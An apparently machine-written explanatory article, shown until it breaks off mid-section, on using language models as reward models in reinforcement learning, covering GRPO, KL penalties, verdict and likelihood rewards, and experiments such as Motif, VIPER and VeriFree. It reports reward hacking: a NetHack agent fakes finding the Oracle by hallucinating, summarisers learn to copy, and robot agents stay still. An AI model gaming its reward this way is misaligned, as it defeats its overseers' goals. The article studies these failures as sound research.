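# Next-token predictors as reward models in reinforcement learning, and the risk of rewarding what people would say

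## What is a next-token predictor, and what does a reward model do?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. No formula can compute this score for much of what people want from a language model, such as a fair summary, a tactful reply or an honest account of a mistake. Developers can instead get the score from a second language model that has learned to predict text. They give this model an instruction and a description of the behaviour, then convert its prediction of how the behaviour would be assessed into the reward. This method is inexpensive and flexible, but it makes the reward depend on what people would be likely to write about the behaviour, which can differ from whether the behaviour was good.

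### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Their example begins "So long and thanks for":

| Next word | Probability | Next word, once "all" has been added | Probability |
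|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | the | 0.77 |
| the | 0.33 | your | 0.17 |
| your | 0.15 | our | 0.04 |
| that | 0.08 | of | 0.02 |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real table is far longer. Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, gives the size of a typical vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. To write, the system draws one token from the table, adds it to the text and computes a new table. The tables can also be used to score text that somebody else wrote, and rewards depend on this use. The probability of "all the" after "So long and thanks for" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the same multiplication works for a passage of any length.

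Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, that is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. Models learn a surprising amount this way. A model that completes "The square root of 4 is" correctly has learned some arithmetic, and one that can name the author of *A Room of One's Own* has learned some literary history. Jurafsky and Martin also give a less welcome example, in which a model that sees enough sentences beginning "The professor said that" may learn to expect "he" next. The loss does not separate facts about the world from habits of the people who wrote the text, because learning either one improves the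 model's predictions.

### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a next-token predictor that has only been pretrained. As Barolo explains, it treats an instruction as text to complete. If asked to explain photosynthesis, it may continue as though the request were the first line of a school worksheet. It can still make a judgement if someone phrases the question as an unfinished document. To classify a sentence's sentiment, for example, Jurafsky and Martin give the model a line about the sentiment that ends in "is:", then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word.

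Instruction tuning continues the training on requests paired with good responses. It uses the same next-token loss on different data and alters all of the model's parameters. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and the result is a chat assistant. Most recent experiments that use a language model as a judge, meaning a model whose assessment of some behaviour becomes the reward, use this kind of assistant rather than a base model. An assistant is convenient because it does what the instruction asks.

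A model tuned on human feedback is also a worse predictor of text than its base model. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two openly released base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned on human feedback. The tuned versions were consistently worse at predicting nine collections of text, which ranged from web pages and scientific papers to chat-assistant dialogues. They did worse even on the dialogues, which resemble the data used to tune them, and the gap remained after both kinds of model were trained further on each collection. The tuned models also concentrated their probability on fewer tokens. On text they had generated themselves, they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models.

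Other measurements support this. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on question answering. The base model's probabilities were already well calibrated for a single wording of a question (calibrated means that answers given a probability of 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time), while the chat model's answers shifted more when the wording changed. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched the style of human writing most closely overall. These are all fairly old open models, and tuning methods have changed since, so the size of the effect in a current judge is uncertain.

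The common claim that such rewards predict what a human would say is close to literally true for a base model, but less so for a tuned judge. When a base model puts 0.9 on "Yes", it is roughly estimating how often a human document with that beginning would continue with "Yes". Further training shifts a tuned judge's probabilities towards whatever the raters and the tuning data favoured, so its 0.9 no longer estimates that frequency. Results from a tuned judge are therefore only indirect evidence about pure predictors, and vice versa.

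### Training a model by reward

In reinforcement learning on text, the model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this as a chain of decisions in which the situation at each step is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. In the simplest setup, the whole answer receives a single score at the end. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the average of R(x, y), the reward for answer y to prompt x, over the policy's own answers.

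The policy can learn without an example answer to copy. It generates answers, and the update makes those that scored well more likely. This process can produce better answers than any demonstrator would have supplied, as well as answers that nobody anticipated when choosing the reward.

Most of the experiments discussed in later sections update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, and recent work such as *SVoT* (2026), on spatial reasoning, still uses it. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, and judges each answer against that estimate. GRPO drops the additional model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard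 deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it applies to every token of the answer. The update makes tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and a clipping rule weakens the incentive to change any token's probability greatly in one update.

If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.32, so their advantages are roughly +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.91 give the same advantages, because GRPO keeps the relative spacing of the scores within a group and discards their absolute level. A judge that gives all four answers high scores, a few hundredths apart, therefore affects the policy as strongly as a judge that separates them sharply. If those few hundredths reflect a turn of phrase, GRPO reinforces that phrasing at full strength. This fails to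 happen only when the scores are exactly tied. *RePO* (2025) points out that when every answer in the group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Nearly all such training can include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model from which the policy started. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the version used with PPO, the penalty for each token is β × log(p/q), where p is the probability that the policy now gives the token, q is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is 0.69β for a token that has become twice as likely and zero for one whose probability has not changed. *DeepSeekMath* gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. A learned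 score is most trustworthy on text like the text it was fitted to, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead of subtracting it from each reward.

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, whether or not the reward is a good goal. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward during a training run. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while being optimized for the lowest possible human ratings. OpenAI had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

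### Where the score comes from

In a video game or a maze, the environment returns the reward. For text, a reward model usually does this instead. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as a proxy objective that stands in for preferences nobody has managed to write down.

The standard way to build a reward model is to fit it to human choices. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model that imitates it, and optimising the policy against that model. OpenAI's 2019 project was an early trial of this on language. Labellers picked the best of four samples from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. For continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 such choices were enough for labellers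 to prefer the trained model to the original 88 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively.

Summarisation took 60,000 choices by labellers and went less well. The policy became what OpenAI called a "smart copying engine". On a set of news articles, only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in its summaries were new, against 96.7 per cent in summaries by people. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, and the researchers found errors in only 1 of 30 news summaries, compared with 24 of 30 from the untrained model. But the labellers also preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the article, to the human summaries, while the researchers thought the human summaries were better. The researchers attributed this to labellers wanting to work fast, since they could quickly check whether a summary copied its source. The policy had learned to produce what labellers chose, which was not quite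 what the researchers wanted.

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic looked for ways to use fewer labels. The reward model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was a language model with an extra output that gives a whole text a single score, r. They trained it on pairs of texts, one better and one worse, with the loss log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better)). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better text leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training pushes the better text's score above the worse one's. Before using purpose-made comparisons, the team trained the model on judgements that people had already made in public on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and on vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reverted. With that preparation, large models learned noticeably more from 500 or 5,000 purpose-made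 pairs, even for summarisation, which is very different from answering questions on a website.

A pretrained predictor might be able to act as a reward model without learning from comparisons, because it has already been trained on a great many reviews, corrections, marks and complaints. A developer gives it the instruction and the behaviour, asks for a verdict, and takes the reward from the probability it puts on a word such as "Yes" or from a written assessment. Pan and colleagues call such judges generative reward models, in contrast with models that have an added scoring output. Many generative reward models also receive some training for the job.

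OpenAI had to collect human labels while training ran. It took about half an hour to get a choice back after producing a sample, and OpenAI often didn't notice drops in label quality until the run was over. With an instructed predictor, a developer who finds that an instruction was wrong can rewrite it and start again. The wording of the goal also affects the reward more directly. In the summarisation project, the request for accuracy influenced the policy only through the choices of hurried labellers. An instructed predictor has the request in its input, although the request's effect depends on how the predictor's training text used such words.

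Next-token predictors also appeal as reward models because their pretraining covers subjects as varied as law, chemistry and etiquette, whereas a scoring output fitted to comparisons of summaries has learned about summaries. Pan and colleagues report that generative reward models generalise better to unfamiliar material than models with a scoring output, and that a written assessment gives people reasons they can inspect. They also list two faults that human labels do not share in the same form. AI judges tend to favour text they generated, and the order in which two answers appear can affect which one they prefer.

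Even a reward model fitted to human choices targets approval, as Casper and colleagues stress, so a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate highly. An instructed next-token predictor can score an answer that nobody has read. Its reward is a prediction, based on other text, of what people would write when assessing that answer. What does a policy learn from such a reward?

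## How can a predictor be asked whether behaviour fits an instruction?

What a policy learns from a predicted assessment depends on how the developer obtains the prediction and turns it into a number. The most direct method is the verdict reward, which is based on the predicted answer to a question about the behaviour. A likelihood reward instead uses the probability of the behaviour itself, without asking a question.

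### From a question to a number

Suppose a policy has to summarise an article accurately in two sentences. The judge's prompt contains that instruction, the article and the policy's summary, and ends with "Does the summary follow the instruction? Answer:". In a single pass, without generating any text, the judge produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The developer needs only the logits for "Yes" and "No".

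If these are 2.0 and 0.5, then e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^0.5 is 1.65, so the share belonging to "Yes" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. The difference between the two logits leads to the same number through the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1:

reward = σ(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

A developer who has some behaviours with trusted verdicts can also calibrate the reward by fitting two constants, a and b:

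reward = σ(a × (logit of "Yes" − logit of "No") + b)

If the fit is good, about 80 per cent of the behaviours that score 0.8 are acceptable. For an overconfident and lenient judge, the fitted values might be a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, and the logits in the example would then give a score of σ(0.25), or 0.56.

Calibration has a limited effect on training because GRPO keeps only the relative spacing of scores. If the reward were the logit difference itself, a and b would cancel out. With the sigmoid, they change only the spacing between answers' scores. The sigmoid mainly flattens the extremes. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. A policy gains little by making a very favourable verdict more certain, unless all the answers in its group score that highly and GRPO magnifies the small differences between them.

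The calculation also ignores every token except "Yes" and "No". A judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.0045, with nearly all the rest on words such as "The" that would begin a longer answer. The reward would still be 0.82, although neither word was a likely continuation. The logarithm of the probability of "Yes", here −3.9, would reflect how unlikely that answer was, but an awkwardly phrased question would also lower this score, even for a good summary.

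### Ratings, comparisons and critiques

A question can ask for a rating from 1 to 5 instead. The developer multiplies each rating by its predicted probability and adds the results:

reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

The developer first rescales the five probabilities to sum to 1, excluding all other tokens. If the rescaled probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the expected rating is 3.7. A second summary with 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.41 and 0.39 gets 4.1. Taking the single most likely rating would give both summaries a 4, and a tie gives GRPO no training signal. However, the average hides disagreement, because an even split between 1 and 5 produces the same reward as putting all the probability on 3.

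In a pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two behaviours. Its choice says nothing about how good either one is in isolation, so the developer collects many choices and fits a score r to each behaviour that makes those choices likely:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the loss that Askell and colleagues used for human choices. Behaviour that leads by 1.5 points is predicted to win 82 per cent of comparisons. A separate reward model usually learns the scores, so that it can assess new behaviour without comparing it to a rival. The scores have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them changes none of the predicted choices.

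Finally, the judge can write a critique before its verdict. The reward is then the probability of "Yes" given the prompt and the critique. This gives the judge space to check a calculation or compare a summary with its source, but it moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Once a critique states that the summary invents a date, "No" is close to certain, and a different critique sampled from the same judge might have missed the date. A developer can reduce this noise by sampling n critiques and averaging the verdicts:

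reward = (1/n) × (verdict 1 + verdict 2 + … + verdict n)

A majority vote works similarly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measured its effect on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, averaged 87.0 per cent with one verdict and 89.6 per cent with a vote of six. The gain was largest on reasoning questions, where the score rose from 84.3 to 89.2 per cent.

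### Training on a language model's verdicts

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested verdict rewards on games simple enough to have known right answers. The judge was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent had done, and the question of whether this met the objective. In two of the three tasks, a program searched the reply for "Yes" or "No", converted it to a reward of 1 or 0, and skipped the episode if it found neither.

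| Task | Correct rewards, GPT-3 | Correct rewards, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The agent had to respond on behalf of an imaginary user who would, for example, refuse anything below 30 per cent. The prompt gave examples instead of stating this rule. With ten examples, GPT-3 did about as well as the baseline, a small classifier trained on the same examples. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate but the classifier did not. Removing the explanation lowered the accuracy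 of GPT-3's rewards by about 32 per cent on average.

For the matrix games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers gave GPT-3 a description and no examples. They asked it which outcomes satisfied a concept such as equality or total welfare, and the baseline prompt named no concept. Agents did better than the accuracy of their rewards would suggest, because they needed to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 had to avoid naming any wrong ones. GPT-3 was less accurate on most concepts when the researchers scrambled the usual pairing of actions and payoffs. This weakness is natural in a model whose knowledge comes from predicting what people have written, and the researchers suspect that its training text included the familiar versions of these games.

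In the negotiation task, an agent bargained over books, hats and balls in a style illustrated by three examples. One style, "versatile", meant never repeating a proposal. The classifier's rewards for this style were as accurate as GPT-3's, but only because it output "no" 96 per cent of the time and most of the behaviour was not versatile. The agent trained with the classifier did worse than the one trained with GPT-3, because a policy learns little from a reward that hardly ever varies. A judge's accuracy on a set of examples can therefore be a poor guide to how useful it is in training.

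Ten people also chose their own styles, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and labelled three negotiations each. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained with the labels reversed. The pilot was small, but it tested objectives for which nobody had written a true reward.

Kwon and colleagues also tried GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. In the negotiation task, GPT-2's rewards were on average 15 per cent less accurate than GPT-3's, and the agents trained on them were 49 per cent less accurate. GPT-2's rewards were still better than the classifier's. Because GPT-2 was both smaller and untuned, the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the lower accuracy.

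#### Rewards for events in a long game

Calling a large judge model after every action is impractical when training takes billions of steps, so *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) collected the judgements beforehand. It used NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens. The chat-tuned, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages. For each pair, it wrote out background information about the game, analysed both messages, and then chose one or neither. A small network learned Bradley–Terry scores from these choices and supplied the reward during training. Motif set low scores to zero and reduced the reward for a message each time it recurred in an episode, which kept the agent from repeatedly pursuing one kind of event.

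An agent trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's preference for events that tend to lead to progress. For example, opening a door earns no points, but people who write about such games know that it is usually a good idea. Rewarding it gives the agent feedback long before the score changes.

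Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated a preference also changed what the agent did. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints about the game, a preference for gold led the agent to collect 106 per cent more gold, and a preference for combat led to 150 per cent more kills. A preference for going deeper led to only 17 per cent more descents.

Motif needed a varied set of messages before training began, which came from agents that had spent a billion steps learning to maximise the game score. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) introduced ONI, a system that removes this requirement by labelling messages as the agent encounters them. The labelling model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also tuned. It writes a one-sentence analysis and then a label, "FOO" for extremely helpful messages and "BAR" for the rest.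 It labelled roughly 810,000 messages during 2 billion steps.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the judgements into reward. The first looked up the stored label for each message, the second trained a classifier on the labels, and the third learned scores from pairwise choices, as Motif had. The classifier matched Motif on three of four tasks and still performed well on the fourth. Looking up labels did nearly as well, and pairwise scores brought no significant gain. The researchers think this may be because the early part of NetHack produces few distinct messages. When they kept only 1 per cent of the labels, the lookup method failed badly, while the classifier generalised to messages without labels and still performed well.

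ONI also trained two agents on opposite goals, one to collect gold without killing monsters and the other to kill monsters without collecting gold. The agents behaved differently, as instructed. A method that needs less compute, which compared each message with the goal by adding up word vectors, produced two almost identical agents, because the goals use much the same words and the sum loses the negation.

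#### Reading the probability directly

Kwon and colleagues had suggested using the probabilities of words as the reward instead of 0 or 1. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that predict text from video. The prompt contains a video of a robot, a statement that the robot completes a named task, and a question about whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True". Repeating the calculation on longer and longer portions of the video gives a curve of the robot's progress.

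They compared this method with GVL, which gives a model shuffled video frames and asks it to write a progress value for each. Both methods used the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 497 successful episodes. The researchers measured how closely the order of the scores matched the frames' order in time, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Reading the probability of "True" scored 0.942, while asking for written numbers scored 0.316. The model's predictions evidently contained information about progress that it could not reliably write as numbers.

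A score that rose with time would also do well on that test, so Chen and colleagues paired videos with the wrong instructions. On 150 successful episodes, the average reward was −1.68 for the right instruction and −5.04 for a wrong one, which correspond to probabilities for "True" of about 0.19 and 0.006. The reward clearly depends on the instruction, but 0.19 is low for a task that the robot completed. The raw number is therefore useful for comparing videos, but not as an estimate of the chance of success.

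The researchers also tried using the probability of the instruction's words, given the video, as the score. This worked less well, and they suggest this is because a video containing an apple makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

The reward was then used to train a real robot arm on six tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. The robot learned by imitating the demonstrations, with more weight given to steps that raised the score. A step that raised it by 2 received a weight of e^(0.2 × 2), or 1.49, and no weight could exceed 2. The robot did better on all six tasks than it did with plain imitation. For example, it placed a doll in a box in 10 out of 10 attempts, up from 7. This is weaker evidence than success in reinforcement learning would be, because the robot was copying human demonstrations and had little opportunity to find behaviour that scored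 well without completing the task.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

Because rewording an instruction can change the reward, a developer can change the reward by accident. Whittingham encountered this in a small project, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, in which a simulated household robot had to reach a piece of fruit without running over a cat. GPT-4o-mini, a tuned model, judged each episode from images. Its prompt never mentioned that the cat mattered. The model described what had happened, explained whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, and then answered true or false.

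The judge accepted 188 of the 6,240 episodes in which the cat died, a false-positive rate of 3.0 per cent. It often misidentified the bloodstain as a spill that the robot might be trying to clean up. A network trained to imitate the verdicts supplied the reward, and the share of episodes in which the cat survived rose from 37.6 to 96.9 per cent. An earlier prompt had asked about actions that "violate" human values instead of actions that "align with" them. Nearly all of the resulting verdicts were negative, which made them useless for training.

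Other experiments found effects ranging from slight to severe:

| Experiment | Judge | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, negotiation | GPT-3, tuned | Synonyms for "stubborn" | Correct rewards fell from 0.97 to 0.91 |
| Kwon and colleagues, negotiation | GPT-3, tuned | Other example negotiations | Correct rewards fell from 0.97 to 0.93 |
| Kwon and colleagues, negotiation | GPT-3, tuned | Other explanations, or none | Correct rewards fell from 0.97 to 0.79 |
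| Chen and colleagues, robot video | Qwen3-VL-8B | Chat template added | Match with time order fell from 0.945 to 0.500 |
| Chen and colleagues, robot video | Molmo2-8B | Chat template added | Match with time order fell from 0.652 to 0.523 |

A chat template is the fixed formatting that marks where a user's message ends and an assistant's reply begins. Adding one cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score by almost half, even though the question stayed the same. This may be because the template changes which text the model is predicting. "True" completes a sentence when there is no template, but with one it has to open an assistant's reply, which could begin in many other ways. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can be used only with chat formatting, and Chen and colleagues think this may partly explain why reading its probabilities worked less well than asking it for numbers.

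The choice of answer token matters too. The researchers chose "True" over alternatives such as "Yes" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes. They recommend checking the prompt and token again for each new model, so the method still needs some examples with known outcomes, even though it needs no training examples.

Small changes in a reward can also have large effects on the behaviour a policy learns. The hardest NetHack task in *Motif* was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the judge's reward and the game's own reward for finding the Oracle succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but they almost never went below the first level. They had learned to make themselves hallucinate by killing and eating a yellow mould, and then to leave the next monster unharmed until it happened to look like the Oracle,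 which the game's check counted as success.

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the judge's prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning. Agents trained with the new version went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score. The first agents had exploited a fault in the game's check, which an agent trained on the game's reward alone never discovered. The judge's reward gave agents the skills to reach this fault, and the prompt's wording determined whether they did. Testing a prompt on a fixed set of examples would be unlikely to reveal such a difference, because it appears only after training.

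### From constitutions to laboratory graders

Language-model developers took up the same idea to replace human raters. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model applies them. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the principles guide critiques and preferences, the preferences become a reward, and the reward trains the policy. Training on a model's judgements is known more generally as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Pan and colleagues argue that it differs from training on human feedback mainly in what the reward means, since the algorithms are much the same.

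A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. Much recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria that can be written for a single prompt. A principle might ask for accuracy, while a rubric for a question about a particular drug might require the answer to give the maximum dose. In the form that Shan and Shao set out, the judge scores each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum:

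reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K

Here, s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. Yes-or-no criteria are easy to combine but coarse, while written critiques express more but are hard to convert into a number. Graded levels fall in between.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to models that research a question and write a report. The judge gives each criterion a whole-number score from 0 to 4, and the developers divide the scores by 4 and average them, weighted by importance. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 on them, its rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. The rubric reward makes up half of the total, formatting and citation quality 20 per cent each, and use of the search tool 10 per cent. A report that met none of the criteria could therefore still receive 0.5 if it was well formatted and well cited and the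 model used the search tool properly.

*V-Rubrics* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about images, using a much larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as the judge. One prompt has the judge check whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer, and another has it score the response on each criterion separately. In one version of the training, the judge also returns the sentence that supports its decision, so the update can reward or penalise the tokens in that sentence instead of treating the whole response alike.

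DeepSeek has moved in this direction, according to its reports. For DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, the developers used the model's own verdicts, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek now trains with rubrics and a generative reward model instead of reward models that output a single score. Rules and test cases still grade tasks that are easy to check.

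That reward model is the policy itself. Reinforcement learning improves the network's ability to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations and makes the scoring highly robust. The rewards reach the released model indirectly, because DeepSeek first trains specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains one final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them.

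Using one network as both policy and judge saves labour, and the judge improves as the policy does. But it also makes the judge less independent. If the network has learned something false, it can write an answer based on that error, and the same error can lead it to approve the answer.

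## Can the probability of the behaviour itself serve as the reward?

A likelihood reward is usually the logarithm of the behaviour's probability under the predictor, so more probable behaviour scores higher. It involves no question, so question wording can't affect the score. An instruction still can, because it comes before the behaviour in the text and changes what is likely to follow.

Whether this is a sensible goal depends heavily on the predictor's training data. A predictor trained only on recordings of experts assigns high probability to expert behaviour, while one trained on the web assigns high probability to whatever people commonly write.

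### Rewarding an agent for predictable video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, tried the favourable case. Their system, VIPER, starts with a network that compresses each small video frame into a grid of 64 or 256 codes, which play the part of tokens. A second network learns to predict the codes of each frame from the frames before it, using only videos of experts. The researchers then freeze this predictor and train an agent. After each of the agent's actions, they compute the probability of the frame that resulted:

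reward = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

The predictor receives no information about the agent's actions or the task's score. It is trained only to predict, with no tuning on human preferences. In most of the experiments, it is given a label identifying the task in the video.

The expert videos came from agents that had already mastered the tasks using the true reward or, for the robot arms, from a motion planner. For the simulated control tasks and the Atari games, the researchers kept only the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes per task. VIPER then trained new agents on 28 tasks without any task reward. On 15 control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the agents did slightly worse than agents trained on the true reward with full information about the simulation. They came close to the reward-trained agents on seven Atari games and beat them on six robot-arm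 tasks, where the true reward arrives only after a long series of correct actions, whereas VIPER gives feedback at every step. A predictor trained on videos of two robot arms also provided a usable reward for a combination of arm and task that was not in its training videos.

#### Why the agent needs an exploration bonus

The most probable sequence of events can be very unlike the sequences that normally occur. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A typical run of 1,000 flips has about 600 heads, and any particular run with 600 heads has a log-probability of 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4, or −673. A run of 1,000 heads has a log-probability of 1,000 × ln 0.6, or −511. An agent that could choose how the coin landed would therefore get the most reward by choosing heads every time, although flipping the coin would practically never produce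 that run. Similarly, a model trained on images of handwritten digits often gives its highest probability to a blank image.

To reproduce typical behaviour, the agent has to match the whole distribution of expert videos. If q is the distribution of the agent's videos and p is the predictor's, the mismatch between them is:

KL(q ‖ p) = −(average of ln p over the agent's videos) − (entropy of q)

Entropy measures how varied the agent's videos are. Raising either the entropy or the log-probability reduces the mismatch, but the likelihood reward includes only the log-probability. The exploration bonus substitutes for the missing entropy term. One version rewards the agent for reaching situations where ten models of the environment make different predictions about what comes next. When the researchers set β, the weight on the bonus, to zero, the agent's behaviour collapsed, and performance improved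 as they increased β.

Even with the bonus, agents could score well by staying still. Robot arms start slowly, so consecutive frames in the demonstrations were nearly identical, and the predictor gave high probability to videos in which nothing moved. Agents trained on this reward rarely moved or touched anything. Using every fourth frame fixed the problem, because a working arm moves visibly over that interval. Agents also often settled into a stationary pose when the reward came from a different kind of video model that could not predict far ahead.

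In the expert videos of the Atari game Pong, the opponent's score was always zero. Once the opponent scored a point, the screen no longer resembled anything in the training data, the reward became noisier, and the agent behaved erratically. Training was more stable when the researchers hid the scoreboard. A likelihood reward depends on everything in the frame, including details that have nothing to do with playing well. Escontrela and colleagues also warn that in an environment with a lot of chance, an agent may prefer situations that are easy to predict over those that are good for the task.

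### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

Developers of language models also use likelihood as a reward in a narrower way. For questions that have reference answers, they let the policy write its reasoning, then replace its answer with the reference answer. They base the reward on how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning. The predictor is usually the policy itself, so no separate judge is needed.

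Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use this probability directly as the reward, in a method called VeriFree:

reward = p(reference answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose the correct answer is "6" and, after some reasoning, the policy would write "6" with probability 0.7. A checker that awards 1 for "6" and 0 for anything else gives an average reward of 0.7 over many attempts. VeriFree uses the probability itself as the reward, so it gives 0.7 every time. The two methods have the same objective as long as only one string counts as correct, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy because they do not depend on which answer the policy samples. The methods are no longer equivalent if "8/5" and "1.6" are both correct and only one is the reference. In a test on mathematics questions, adding the alternative correct answers improved results slightly.

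Zhou and colleagues trained base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model built to check whether an answer matches the reference. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas:

| Base model | Before training | Trained with the checker | Trained with VeriFree |
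|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree therefore did about as well as the checker without the cost of running one.

#### Combining the token probabilities

An answer usually has several tokens, and the way a developer combines their probabilities turns out to matter a great deal. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare two cases that differ only in the first token, perhaps because the policy expected a synonym:

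| Token probabilities | Product | Logarithm of the product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0063 | −5.07 | 0.54 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.0315 | −3.46 | 0.55 |

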